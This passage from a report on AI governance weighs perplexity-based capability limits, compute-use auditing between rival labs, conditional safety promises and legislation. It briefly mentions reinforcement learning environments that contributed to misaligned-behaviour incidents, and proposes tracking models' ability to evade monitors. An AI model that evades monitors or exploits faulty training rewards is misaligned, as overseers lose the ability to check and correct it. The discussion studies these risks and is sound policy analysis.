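A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A safety margin needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that perplexity gives only a lower bound.

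Developers would also respond to the limit. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, reports that the company uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore bring the danger threshold closer by making models of a given ability less well behaved. Kaplan is also concerned that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

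Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some indication of how fast such a margin would shrink. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its perplexity before the later stages of training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

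Suppose regulators set a perplexity limit that leaves models 14 points below the score they consider dangerous. Even with the limit, developers would cover that distance in about two years, compared with about one year without it. To preserve the original margin, regulators would have to keep tightening the limit and forbid models they used to allow.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models, especially once a limit has made later training the main way to improve them. Developers who can no longer compete on perplexity would probably work harder on everything else, so the leak could well exceed 52 per cent. Doubling the time before a margin runs out is still useful if people use that time to improve monitoring.

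Developers could also game perplexity outright. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but accepts that a developer could easily and deliberately worsen its model's score on a known set of texts.

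Kaplan would replace the single limit with several, also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures gives developers fewer ways around the rules if they must meet every limit, but more ways if a good score on one measure can excuse a bad score on another.

### Checking on rivals

A developer that can't see what its rivals are doing has to trust them or assume the worst. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Under a pacing agreement, the share of computing used to improve capabilities might fall from 66 to 20 per cent, with much more going to customers.

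This controls the research that produces stronger models rather than a score that models can reach in other ways. It also answers Zach Stein-Perlman's objection in a comment on Manheim's post. If a limit applies only to finished models, developers accumulate better algorithms while it holds, and a rival that steals them may leap ahead.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. The hardest judgement is deciding which research counts, because work on making a model follow instructions may also make it more capable.

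Verification also conflicts with commercial secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer view of its progress, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. In the race model, such openness makes matters worse because companies cannot agree to a limit. If real companies published their progress without agreeing to a limit, each could likewise see exactly how little time it has for safety. An auditor who sees everything but reports only whether a company has kept its promise would avoid much of this problem.

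### Promises that depend on other promises

The chip game shows why a promise that depends on what competitors do, like some of Anthropic's, can work. Suppose that whenever one student keeps back a €1 chip, the other nine find out and each keep one back too. The first student then loses 20 cents ten times over, or €2, to save €1, and does better to pay in. If the others notice only with probability *q*, paying in is still worthwhile when

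0.20 + 1.80 × *q* > 1

which holds if they notice at least 45 per cent of the time. Inspection can be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

Retaliation is more troubling among AI developers than among students, who lose some money by it, because developers who retaliate by racing increase the danger for everyone. A fine or the loss of a licence would deter cheating without adding to that danger, but companies can't impose these penalties on each other. Some forms of coordination between competitors are also legally difficult, so Amodei thinks they need government support.

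Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Companies could combine the two approaches by keeping a minimum margin whatever their rivals do and promising a wider one if others match it. Anthropic's six-week delay is close to keeping a minimum margin, but it is a single decision and doesn't commit the company to another delay.

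### Limits that bind everyone

A law removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers. Amodei's November essay calls for legislation to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers.

Even so, a lead gives American regulators some room. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead, they could hold back by 1.7 to 3.3 doublings before Chinese developers caught up, assuming those developers kept up the latest pace estimated by METR. Chinese developers might be slower without new American models to learn from, or faster if they stole the research. Even a 12-month lead wouldn't quite cover the 3.7 doublings in the previous section's budget, let alone a margin for uncertainty about where the danger threshold is.

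A wider margin would therefore need either China's agreement or a longer American lead. Amodei wants to pursue both by seeking cooperation on safety while keeping export controls on advanced chips. These aims conflict, since China has less reason to agree to a common limit with a country trying to keep it behind. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could warn each side of the other's accidents, but neither government has agreed to stop at any particular level.
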